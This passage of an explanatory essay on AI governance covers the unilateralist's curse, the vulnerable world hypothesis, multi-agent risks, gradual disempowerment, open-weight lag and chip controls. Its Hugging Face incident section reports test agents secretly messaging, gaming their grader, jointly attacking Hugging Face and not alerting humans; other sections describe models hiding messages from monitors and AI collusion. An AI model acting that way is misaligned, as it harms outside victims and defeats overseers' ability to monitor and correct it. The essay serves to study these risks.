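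Agreement of this kind doesn't improve anyone's judgement. If a standard test fails to detect a danger, everyone who relies on it will miss the danger too, and all 20 may publish. Developers would do better to pool their evidence before deciding, so that their common judgement is better than each one's own. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this where possible, but they note that people who have seen the same facts often still disagree, and that sharing the facts may itself be the dangerous step.

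Their other remedies don't need agreement. A developer who thinks a release would be beneficial can consider why everyone else with a similar model has held back, and demand stronger evidence before going ahead. Or the developers can leave the decision to a vote or to the law, whatever each of them privately thinks. Their slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". They also point out a gap in relying on national law. If every developer obeys its own government, the governments are then deciding separately, and the most permissive one decides for the world.

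The curse also works in reverse. If 20 regulators could each veto a release, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a good model, at least one would block it 88 per cent of the time. Anyone who takes the arithmetic as a reason for control should prefer a majority vote or a single accountable body to a long chain of approvals.

The best reason to doubt the argument is that, as Bostrom and his co-authors concede, much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against it. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes up this point. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did damage. They also suggest that past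 societies were so deferential that they benefited from some rashness, and that scientists, who now win prizes for being first, may no longer need encouragement to be rash.

Another reason for caution with model weights is that a developer can't undo publishing them, whereas one who wrongly holds a model back can publish it next year and loses a year's benefits. This difference matters a great deal if the model is very dangerous and hardly at all if the worst it can do is write spam.

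### The vulnerable world hypothesis

How much harm a single release could do is therefore central, and Bostrom took up the extreme case in a later paper about technology in general, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and some have been grey, for moderately harmful or mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have never drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

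Bostrom asked readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce. In Bostrom's scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. Szilard couldn't have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and other physicists would have worked it out anyway. Governments might have banned physics research and then tried to confiscate glass and batteries. Bostrom thinks many cities would still have been destroyed by extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

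Altman's answer about Dr. Evil fails in this world, because a good majority can restrain a bad few only if it can stop or survive an attack. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of setting off such a device, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them would do so in a given year, however decent the rest were.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or something equally bad, such as a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The default condition, which is roughly the world as it is, has three features. States can't reliably prevent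 individuals and small groups from doing illegal things. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis doesn't imply that AI is a black ball. It would bear on dispersed AI if a widely available model could guide almost anyone through building a weapon of this kind, because the model would then be as dangerous as the weapon.

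Bostrom argues that to survive any black ball of the easy-nukes type, the world would need to be able to stop almost every individual from using it. He thinks this would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before the invention appears. He also lists narrower measures against particular dangers. For biology, he suggests background checks in some laboratories, and selling DNA synthesis as a service from a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anybody buy a machine. Companies already sell closed AI models in much the same way, since customers get the output and the provider can see what they ask for.

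Universal surveillance is much harder to defend than monitored DNA synthesis. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* summarises the economist Robin Hanson (2018) as sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and as stressing the dangers of relying too much on stronger governance. One such danger is that a state able to stop any small group from building a weapon can also stop any small group from organising an opposition. If AI does the watching, no informer or police officer can refuse to help, which is the loss that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Surveillance meant to prevent a danger from dispersed power would then create one from concentrated power, and Bostrom's political problem would return in a worse form.

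People would also have to accept the surveillance before anyone knew whether a black ball existed, and they might live under it for generations without one ever appearing. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't settle whether such surveillance would be desirable, which also depends on other considerations. His argument is strongest when a specific technology is known to be cheap and devastating, and a narrow measure could keep it out of most people's hands. Even perfect policing would not help with the control problem, because a government that can see everything its citizens do with AI may still not know how to make its own AI do what it intends.

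## Would many competing AI systems keep humans in control?

Sam Altman said in 2015 that many AIs would keep a bad one in check, applying to AI an old idea about states called the balance of power. A country can be safe even if its neighbours are untrustworthy, as long as enough of them will band together against any that attacks. Suppose an AI system starts moving its owner's money into accounts of its own and breaking into other companies' computers. According to this argument, the bank's AI would flag the transfers, other companies' security systems would block the break-ins, and a rival developer's model would help the police trace what happened.

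Many competing AI systems would keep humans in control only if some of them reliably served people and raised an alarm when another system misbehaved. Those systems would have to match the misbehaving one in skill, speed and the number of copies they can run. They would also have to avoid all failing at once for the same reason, and avoid colluding against people, whether with the misbehaving system or with one another.

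### A thousand copies of three models

Developers train few leading models. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the cost of each model over millions of running copies. If a thousand companies each deploy an AI agent, and all the agents run on three base models, the agents have only three sets of faults among them.

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of missing a certain kind of fraud. If a thousand watchers are all copies of it and miss the same things, 999 of them add nothing. Three base models that each had the same 10 per cent chance, but whose faults were unrelated, would all miss it only one time in a thousand.

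As with developers' decisions about whether to publish their weights, though, the models' mistakes are probably not independent, because their makers use similar methods and much of the same internet text. If the three models succeeded or failed together half the time, the chance that they all missed the fraud would be about 5 per cent. Adding more models of the same kind would never bring it below 5 per cent.

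The Gradient Institute points out that when agents with the same fault check one another's work, they all reach the same wrong answer with high confidence. The person in charge may not notice the problem, because the agreement looks like several successful checks.

Similar systems might also cooperate more easily. In the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. A model playing against a copy of itself could reason that the copy will make the same choice, so cooperating is better. Hammond and colleagues list this reasoning as a possible way to avoid conflict between AI agents. But if one copy is supposed to report the other to a human, the same reasoning might lead both to keep quiet.

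### Too little cooperation, and too much

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but get in each other's way. In conflict, their goals differ, and they miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, they cooperate where people need them to compete.

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different rules for letting an emergency vehicle pass. One was trained on the American rule, to pull over to the right, and the other on an Indian rule, to pull over to the left. Before this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. Afterwards they failed in 31, although each was following a sensible rule. The researchers expect failures like this to become rarer as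 agents get better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate.

Conflict is harder to get rid of, because it can happen even when every agent does exactly what its owner wants. In one experiment, Piatti and others had language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced of the 15 models, the shared resource survived only 54 per cent of the time. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But however clever an agent is, it still has a reason to catch more fish before the others do.

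German petrol stations provide a real case of apparent collusion. Many adopted pricing software from 2017, and researchers later found that it had raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two sellers and by 9 per cent in competitive markets generally. The programs had apparently learned not to undercut one another. Nothing had gone wrong for the owners, but motorists paid more. In Bostrom's terms this is a political problem, and competition between several programs did not prevent it.

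Agents may also be able to hide their cooperation from a watcher. In a test by Motwani and others, one model had to pass a secret message to another inside innocent-looking text while an equally capable model looked out for it. GPT-2 never succeeded, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 26 per cent. The researchers had told the models to try, so the test measured whether they could hide messages, not whether they would do so unprompted.

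### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides some evidence about unprompted cooperation. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which tens of thousands of agents worked at the same time, each on its own hacking puzzle and supposedly isolated from the others. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

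Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of the puzzles were impossible to solve in the way the instructions required. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to fool the program that marked their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked. Some agents assigned tasks to the rest. Others gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the group.

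Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board as the attack accelerated. Over 90 per cent quickly joined in, whereas some should have opposed the attack if the balance-of-power argument held. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that this was outside their task. One noted that its task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part and a few that limited what they did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did, either because they did not see this as part of their task or because they saw no easy way to do it.

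An agent that refuses to take part in an attack but tells no one does little to help the victim. The attack slowed when many agents stopped running at once, probably because something outside the group shut them down, and Hugging Face then locked out the rest. Developers could at least give agents an obvious way to report other agents to a person, though agents would still have to use it.

The incident is limited evidence about how a varied ecosystem would behave. About 95 per cent of the agents ran a single internal research model, and nearly all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models also had reduced safeguards. The agents had similar puzzles and the same reason to cheat, and none was assigned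 to protect Hugging Face. Agents from several developers, some of them guarding the target, might have behaved differently. The 90 per cent figure also leaves out the many agents that never found the message board, and nobody knows what they would have done.

The incident shows that near-copies with a common motive cannot be relied on to police one another, but not that AI systems in general will side together. The clean-up slightly supports having a variety of AI systems, since Hugging Face's staff could turn to Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2 when Claude refused to help.

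The investigation itself ran into the problem of similar watchers. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. They caught it making errors and taking the side of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but said they could not be confident that they would have noticed if it had.

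### Losing control without a rogue system

The balance-of-power argument assumes that there is an offender to stop. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered what might happen to people in a multipolar outcome, where there are many powerful AI systems or owners and none is dominant. He compared workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, but cars and tractors replaced them, and their number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Human wages could likewise fall below what a person needs to live on if machines do the same work for less. Unlike horses, people can own capital, so those with shares or land might become very rich, while those without would depend on other people's generosity. Bostrom also thought the balance might not last, because a later advance could put one power far ahead.

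Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry from wages to culture and government in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well at present partly because neither can run without people. As AI takes over the work, people could gradually lose their influence, even if no AI system rebels.

The process might start with two delivery companies. Both use AI to plan routes, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, and a manager at each approves every decision. The first company drops the approvals. It can now answer customers in seconds while its competitor takes a day, and it saves the managers' salaries. The second company loses business until it does the same. Neither board thinks it has given up control, because each could bring the approvals back tomorrow.

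After a few years that is no longer true. The managers have left, and young people have not trained for jobs they expected to disappear, so nobody at either company could run the business without the AI. Either board could buy a second AI to check the first, but it would have to trust the second one's findings without being able to verify them. Putting people back in charge would take years of training, while customers went elsewhere.

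By then, the outsiders who might have forced the companies to change are weaker too. People who don't work for a company can't go on strike against it, and boycotts only work if people have money to withhold, which for most people comes from wages. Kulveit and colleagues report that pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If pay for labour falls towards zero and nobody redistributes the money, consumer spending will become a much smaller share of output, and companies will have less reason to care what consumers think.

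A government that gets its taxes from AI companies instead of workers would depend less on its citizens and have a strong reason to keep the companies happy. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can more easily ignore the public. Governments also compete with each other, and a country whose officers review every military decision may fear one whose AI acts immediately. If a government automates its army and police, it no longer has to worry that soldiers and police officers will refuse orders. At the end of this process, people may still vote, own shares and sit on boards, but they no longer have the skills, money or cooperative officials they would need to take back control.

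Every AI system in this example did what its owner asked, so there was no offender for the others to stop. Competition, which was supposed to protect people, made each company and state give way. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that governments, markets and culture will restrain one another. For example, a state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would keep people out of poverty but leave them dependent on the state.

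Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had told a similar story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In it, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors and begin to trade mostly with one another. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can prove in court that they are doing harm. By the time people want to shut the companies down, a government could do so only by fighting a civil war. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and air that humans need. In a second version, engineers are automated before managers, and the outcome is the same. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, changing one company's behaviour may achieve little.

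The story's ending is harder to believe than its beginning. If each company's AI served its shareholders, it would not let them run out of air, and it would presumably warn them long before that. The story therefore seems to need a failure of control. Critch answers that control comes in degrees. A board tells its AI to consult it less often because other boards are doing the same, and the AI obeys, but it then makes more decisions that the board would not have made. All the boards would prefer to slow down together but cannot reach an agreement, and competition law may forbid one. This explains well how owners could lose touch with their companies, but it is less convincing about why capable AI systems, all acting for people who want to live, could not negotiate a way out.

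Much also depends on how much human approval slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the one that requires human approval grows by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 5 per cent. The faster company takes about 36 years to become twice as large as the slower one, which leaves time for public opinion and the law to change. If the growth rates are 5 and 15 per cent, it takes less than eight years. The case for gradual disempowerment rests more on reasoning and historical comparison than on measurements, though Kulveit and colleagues propose collecting some, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

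*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like theirs, points out that these scenarios also assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This may not happen. Voters who are losing their jobs can elect someone who promises to stop it, and they would probably have several elections to do so before their votes stopped mattering. Companies also lose customers if too few people have an income. These checks work best early on, when the harm is small and hardest to see.

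### Limited services and rules for agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued that people can have very capable AI without creating systems that compete for power. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed using many services, each of which does a limited task with limited resources. One service might design a bridge, a second estimate its cost and a third look for weaknesses, and people would then decide whether to build it. No service needs a goal that outlasts its task. Drexler has also argued that collusion becomes harder as the number of systems grows and as they differ more in what they know and do, which is a reason to prefer many different services to many copies of one.

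Hammond and colleagues count modular designs like Drexler's among the safety methods that researchers should test for collusion. The agents in the Hugging Face incident each had a single puzzle to solve, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but the barriers between them failed. Some could also run for days, so they lacked the limits Drexler intended. A greater difficulty may be that customers will want one agent that designs the bridge, hires the builder and pays the bills. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act alone to have a competitive advantage over those that wait for a person. If that is right, companies will be tempted to combine Drexler's services and leave out the human decision.

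Other researchers accept that agents will trade with one another and want to set the rules for that trade. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and others suggest giving agents a "sandbox" economy, with auctions to share out resources fairly and controls on what passes between the sandbox and the human economy. These controls could help keep a crash among the agents from spreading. There is a little evidence that market rules can affect collusion. Hammond and colleagues cite work showing that collusion between pricing programs is harder when the market only allows prices to move in larger steps. But most such research covers simple markets. Methods for teaching agents to reward one another's cooperation have likewise worked in simple simulations, but in early 2025 no one had made them work for language-model agents in real markets.

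The law could also require every delivery company to keep trained people who approve its large contracts, which would remove the advantage that the first company gained by dropping its approvals. Critch favours similar measures to reduce competitive pressure and make agreements easier to reach, alongside work on making individual systems safer. In one version of his story, though, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. An approval requirement would therefore work best in a market too large for companies to abandon, or if the main competing countries adopted it together.

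## How fast do AI capabilities spread, and can control of chips slow them?

Bostrom feared that developers would be too close in capability for any of them to pause, and Altman hoped that this closeness would stop any of them from dominating. Both expectations depend on how long a new ability stays with the developer that first produced it.

AI capabilities spread in several ways. A developer can publish a model's weights, as Moonshot AI does, or a thief can steal them. A rival can train its own model on the original model's answers, which is called distillation, or wait until training becomes cheaper and build something similar. People with modest computers can pool them to train a model that none of them could train alone. Copying weights needs almost no hardware, but running a large model needs a lot and training one needs far more, so control of chips slows some of these routes much more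 than others.

### How far behind the open models are

Researchers measure the lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's test score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January. It had estimated three months the previous October.

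A single model's lag is much less certain than the average lag. Epoch AI's margin of error for K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days later.

At OpenAI's pace, open developers would need more than four months to close a four-month lag, even if the leaders stopped improving. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by that much.

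The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one from five months before. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

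AISI summed up these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months. That fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which got less far into the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put V4-Pro eight months behind in general ability. The more recent figures in this table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

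| Source and date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| CAISI, tests in April 2026, via Digital Watch | General, V4-Pro only | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photographs of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
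| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The testers used different tasks and methods, so the rows don't show a trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shortened since 2025, but it warned against assuming that this would continue. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and open developers had not yet matched them. Epoch AI's longer figure for October may reflect those jumps.

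The true lag could be somewhat shorter or longer than these estimates. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its methods to get the best out of them. But developers can train their models with well-known public tests in mind, which may make a trailing model look closer to the leaders than it is. Release dates also leave out the time a closed model spends inside the company before release. OpenAI had not released the model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so no table of released models would have included it. Defenders with early access to closed models can use the lag to prepare, and by these estimates they have months rather than years.

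### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to paying users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In its launch post, the company conceded that K3 was weaker overall than the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but claimed that it beat every other model tested.

By Moonshot AI's own figures, how K3 compares with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol varies by subject. On DeepSWE, a programming test, K3 scored 67.5, against 70 for Fable 5 and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored slightly higher than both at finding information on the web. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scored 23.4, against 28.6 for Fable 5 and 32.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the comparisons are unreliable. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on a test of very long programming jobs, but Anthropic's service had switched from Fable 5 to another model on 35 per cent of the tasks, and Moonshot AI acknowledges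 that this may have lowered Fable's score.

Government testers found K3 much further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent, while the leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, according to The Decoder. The most serious result was running code of the model's own choosing, which the American models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average and K3 for none.

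On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results are evidence of what K3 could do to a small, badly protected company, but not to a well-guarded one. K3 was still a large improvement on GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released a month earlier.

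### Copying a stronger model

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness in hacking. It also reported that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic's models.

A developer that distils gives the teacher model a large number of tasks, keeps the good answers and fine-tunes its own model on them. The student can then imitate only the answers the teacher gave. If the teacher solves programming problems but refuses to write attacks, the student gets plenty of examples of programming and hardly any of attacks. K3's scores fit that pattern, but they are weak evidence for the accusation of distillation. The company may instead have put most of its effort into programming, or lacked the compute to repeat the jump of April 2026.

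Distillation shortens the lag because the follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's experiments. The follower doesn't need the leader's weights, methods or chips, but it does need a good model of its own to start from and enough compute to train it. Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, since the follower has nothing left to copy once its model is as good as the leader's. A closed developer can watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts, but it can't keep its model's answers secret because it sells them.

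Theft of a model's weights would remove the lag for anyone who had the file. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum without Meta's consent. A thief who kept a stolen model private would gain that model but not the ability to train the next one. If the thief published the weights, anyone could download them, as with an open release. In either case, users would still need the computing power to run the model.

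### Downloading is not running

To run a model, a computer has to hold the model's weights in the fast memory of its AI chips. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that divides most of its weights into groups called experts. For each token, or short piece of text, it uses 16 of its 896 experts, and so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights. This reduces the calculation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different experts.

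The number of chips needed just to hold the weights is

chips = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory per chip

K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) each. A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 would need 18 such chips.

The real figure is a little higher, since the 1.56-terabyte download would fill 20 such chips. The four-bit format stores an extra scaling number for each small block of weights, and parts of the model probably use more than four bits. A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. The technical recipe for running Moonshot AI's model, written before the release, allows 1,680 gigabytes, or 21 chips.

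In practice, operators need more than that, partly because these chips usually come in servers of eight. Spheron, a cloud company, found that eight of Nvidia's B200 chips have about 25 gigabytes too little memory, so an operator has to pay for a second server. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, says K3 barely fits on a single server of the newer B300 chips.

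| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips to run K3 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 32 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 16 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 |

These set-ups are enough to make K3 work. For efficient service to many users, Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips.

Few people own such machines, but anyone with enough money can rent them. Hyperstack, another cloud company, ran K3 for 64 dollars an hour at its "spot" rate, a discounted price for capacity the provider can take back. At that rate, a month of continuous use would cost about 46,000 dollars, which a small company could pay but most individuals would not. Beyond the hardware, the licence adds little obstacle for private users. TechInformed reports that the licence's conditions for large businesses do not apply to internal use.

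The barrier also falls over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. If that pattern continues, someone who can't run K3 today may be able to run a much smaller model with similar abilities in 2027.

### The falling cost of training

Training is getting cheaper too. Researchers find methods that need less calculation to reach the same result, and a dollar buys more calculation as chips improve. If *C* is what it costs today to train a model to a certain level of ability, then

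cost after *t* years = *C* / (*a* × *h*)^*t*

where *a* is the yearly gain from better algorithms and *h* is the yearly gain in what hardware delivers for the money. Suppose a model costs 100 million dollars today, and hardware improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, which doubles its value in a little over two and a half years. If *a* is 3, training becomes 3.9 times cheaper each year. After three years, the cost has fallen by a factor of 3.9³, or about 59, to 1.7 million dollars.

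| Yearly gain from algorithms (*a*) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $38 million | $15 million | $5.7 million |
| 3 | $26 million | $6.6 million | $1.7 million |
| 6 | $13 million | $1.6 million | $0.2 million |

The result depends heavily on *a*, because any error in it compounds every year. Doubling *a* from 3 to 6 makes the model eight times cheaper after three years. Nobody knows *a* precisely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That makes *a* about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. After three years, the 100-million-dollar model would cost 7.8 million dollars if *a* is 1.8 and 0.3 million if it is 5.3.

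More recent evidence doesn't settle the matter. Moonshot AI claims that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which it released a year earlier. This is close to the middle estimate, but the company is describing its own product.

Epoch AI's figures include a much more extreme case. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and scores 147.4 on the index. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months later, scored 148.2, and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or 86 times fewer. Better algorithms can hardly explain the whole difference. Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, and K2.5's developers could build on what others had published. The compute a follower needs can therefore fall much faster than the formula predicts, for reasons that have little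 to do with general progress in algorithms.

The formula also leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, so a team with 1.7 million dollars could not necessarily produce the model. It gives the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, and the leading developers will have passed that level by then.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient training. More people can afford a given ability (the access effect), and those who could already afford it get more for the same money (the performance effect). Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion on training and a small one spends $10 million. If both get 3.9 times as much for their money next year, the small company can reach a level it couldn't afford before, but the leader also reaches a new level and still has a hundred times as much effective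 compute.

Large developers would therefore usually discover a dangerous ability first, while it was still too expensive for almost everyone else. That gives them and their governments some warning. Their lead helps less if the danger doesn't depend on who is ahead. A model that could guide a terrorist through making a weapon would be just as dangerous even if a better one existed elsewhere. The lead can also disappear on tasks with a natural limit, once followers can do them perfectly too.

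### Why chips are a chokepoint

Governments that want to slow the spread of AI capabilities have looked mainly at chips. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why compute is easier to govern than AI's other inputs. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes tens of thousands of chips or more, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A manufacturer can refuse to sell someone a chip, and a chip can be in only one data centre at a time. A file of model weights is much harder to control because anyone who has it can copy it. Officials can also count chips and look up how fast they are. Very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their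 finest patterns.

Chip controls have most effect on the largest training runs. To see why, suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is roughly what an H100 achieves in training. With Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that various models needed, the developer could repeat their training in these times:

| Model | Estimated operations | Time on 10,000 chips |
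|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 12 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 17 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 6 months |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 4 years |

A developer that cannot get more than 10,000 chips is effectively shut out of runs like Grok 4's, because training would take so long that the model would be years out of date when finished. It can still train a model like K2.5 in under three weeks. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but even if they were three times too high, those models would still take much longer to train than K2.5 on the same chips.

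The cost formula gives a similar answer. If a government could stop a country's chips from improving, *h* would stay at 1. With *a* at 3, the 100-million-dollar model would cost 3.7 million dollars after three years instead of 1.7 million. The delay would be less than a year because most of the saving comes from algorithms, which spread as ideas. Denying the country chips altogether would have a much larger effect.

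The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the limits several times. Moonshot AI reported in its launch post that it ran some of K3's tests on the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under the American rules. The H20 calculates much more slowly than the H100 but has more memory, which makes it better suited to running models than to training them. Moonshot also mentioned tests on chips from another, unnamed manufacturer. If Chinese manufacturers catch up, American control over China's access to advanced chips will gradually disappear. The restrictions give those manufacturers a large market to aim for.

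It is hard to judge whether the restrictions have worked. Chinese developers trained their recent open-weight models with perhaps a tenth to a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-5 or Grok 4, as you would expect if they were short of chips. But OpenAI, which had no such shortage, trained its open-weight gpt-oss-120b with about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, so developers may also choose small training runs for other reasons. Despite the restrictions, a Chinese company released an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Chinese models are only months behind the leaders. They might have been level or ahead without the restrictions, but nobody can observe that alternative, so we can't tell from the size of the lag how much of it the restrictions caused.

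Chip controls also don't prevent a company that owns its chips lawfully from releasing its models openly. Meta and OpenAI have both published weights, and anyone abroad who downloads them benefits from American chips without importing any. Rules that apply only to large training runs also miss some capable models. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023, so a rule that began at 10²⁵ would have covered it but missed Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher. A government could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but it would have to inspect more and more ordinary companies and universities. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute controls can threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

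Chips still limit how many copies of a model anyone can run after its release, and the harm someone can do with an AI agent often depends on that number.

### Training over the internet

Decentralised training could weaken chip controls by making large runs harder to detect, but slow communication between machines makes it difficult. When many machines train one model, each computes changes to the weights from different examples, and all of them have to combine their changes. In a data centre, fast cables let the chips do this after every step. Machines that did this over ordinary internet connections would spend most of their time waiting, so decentralised projects let each machine take many steps alone before it shares a compressed summary of its changes.

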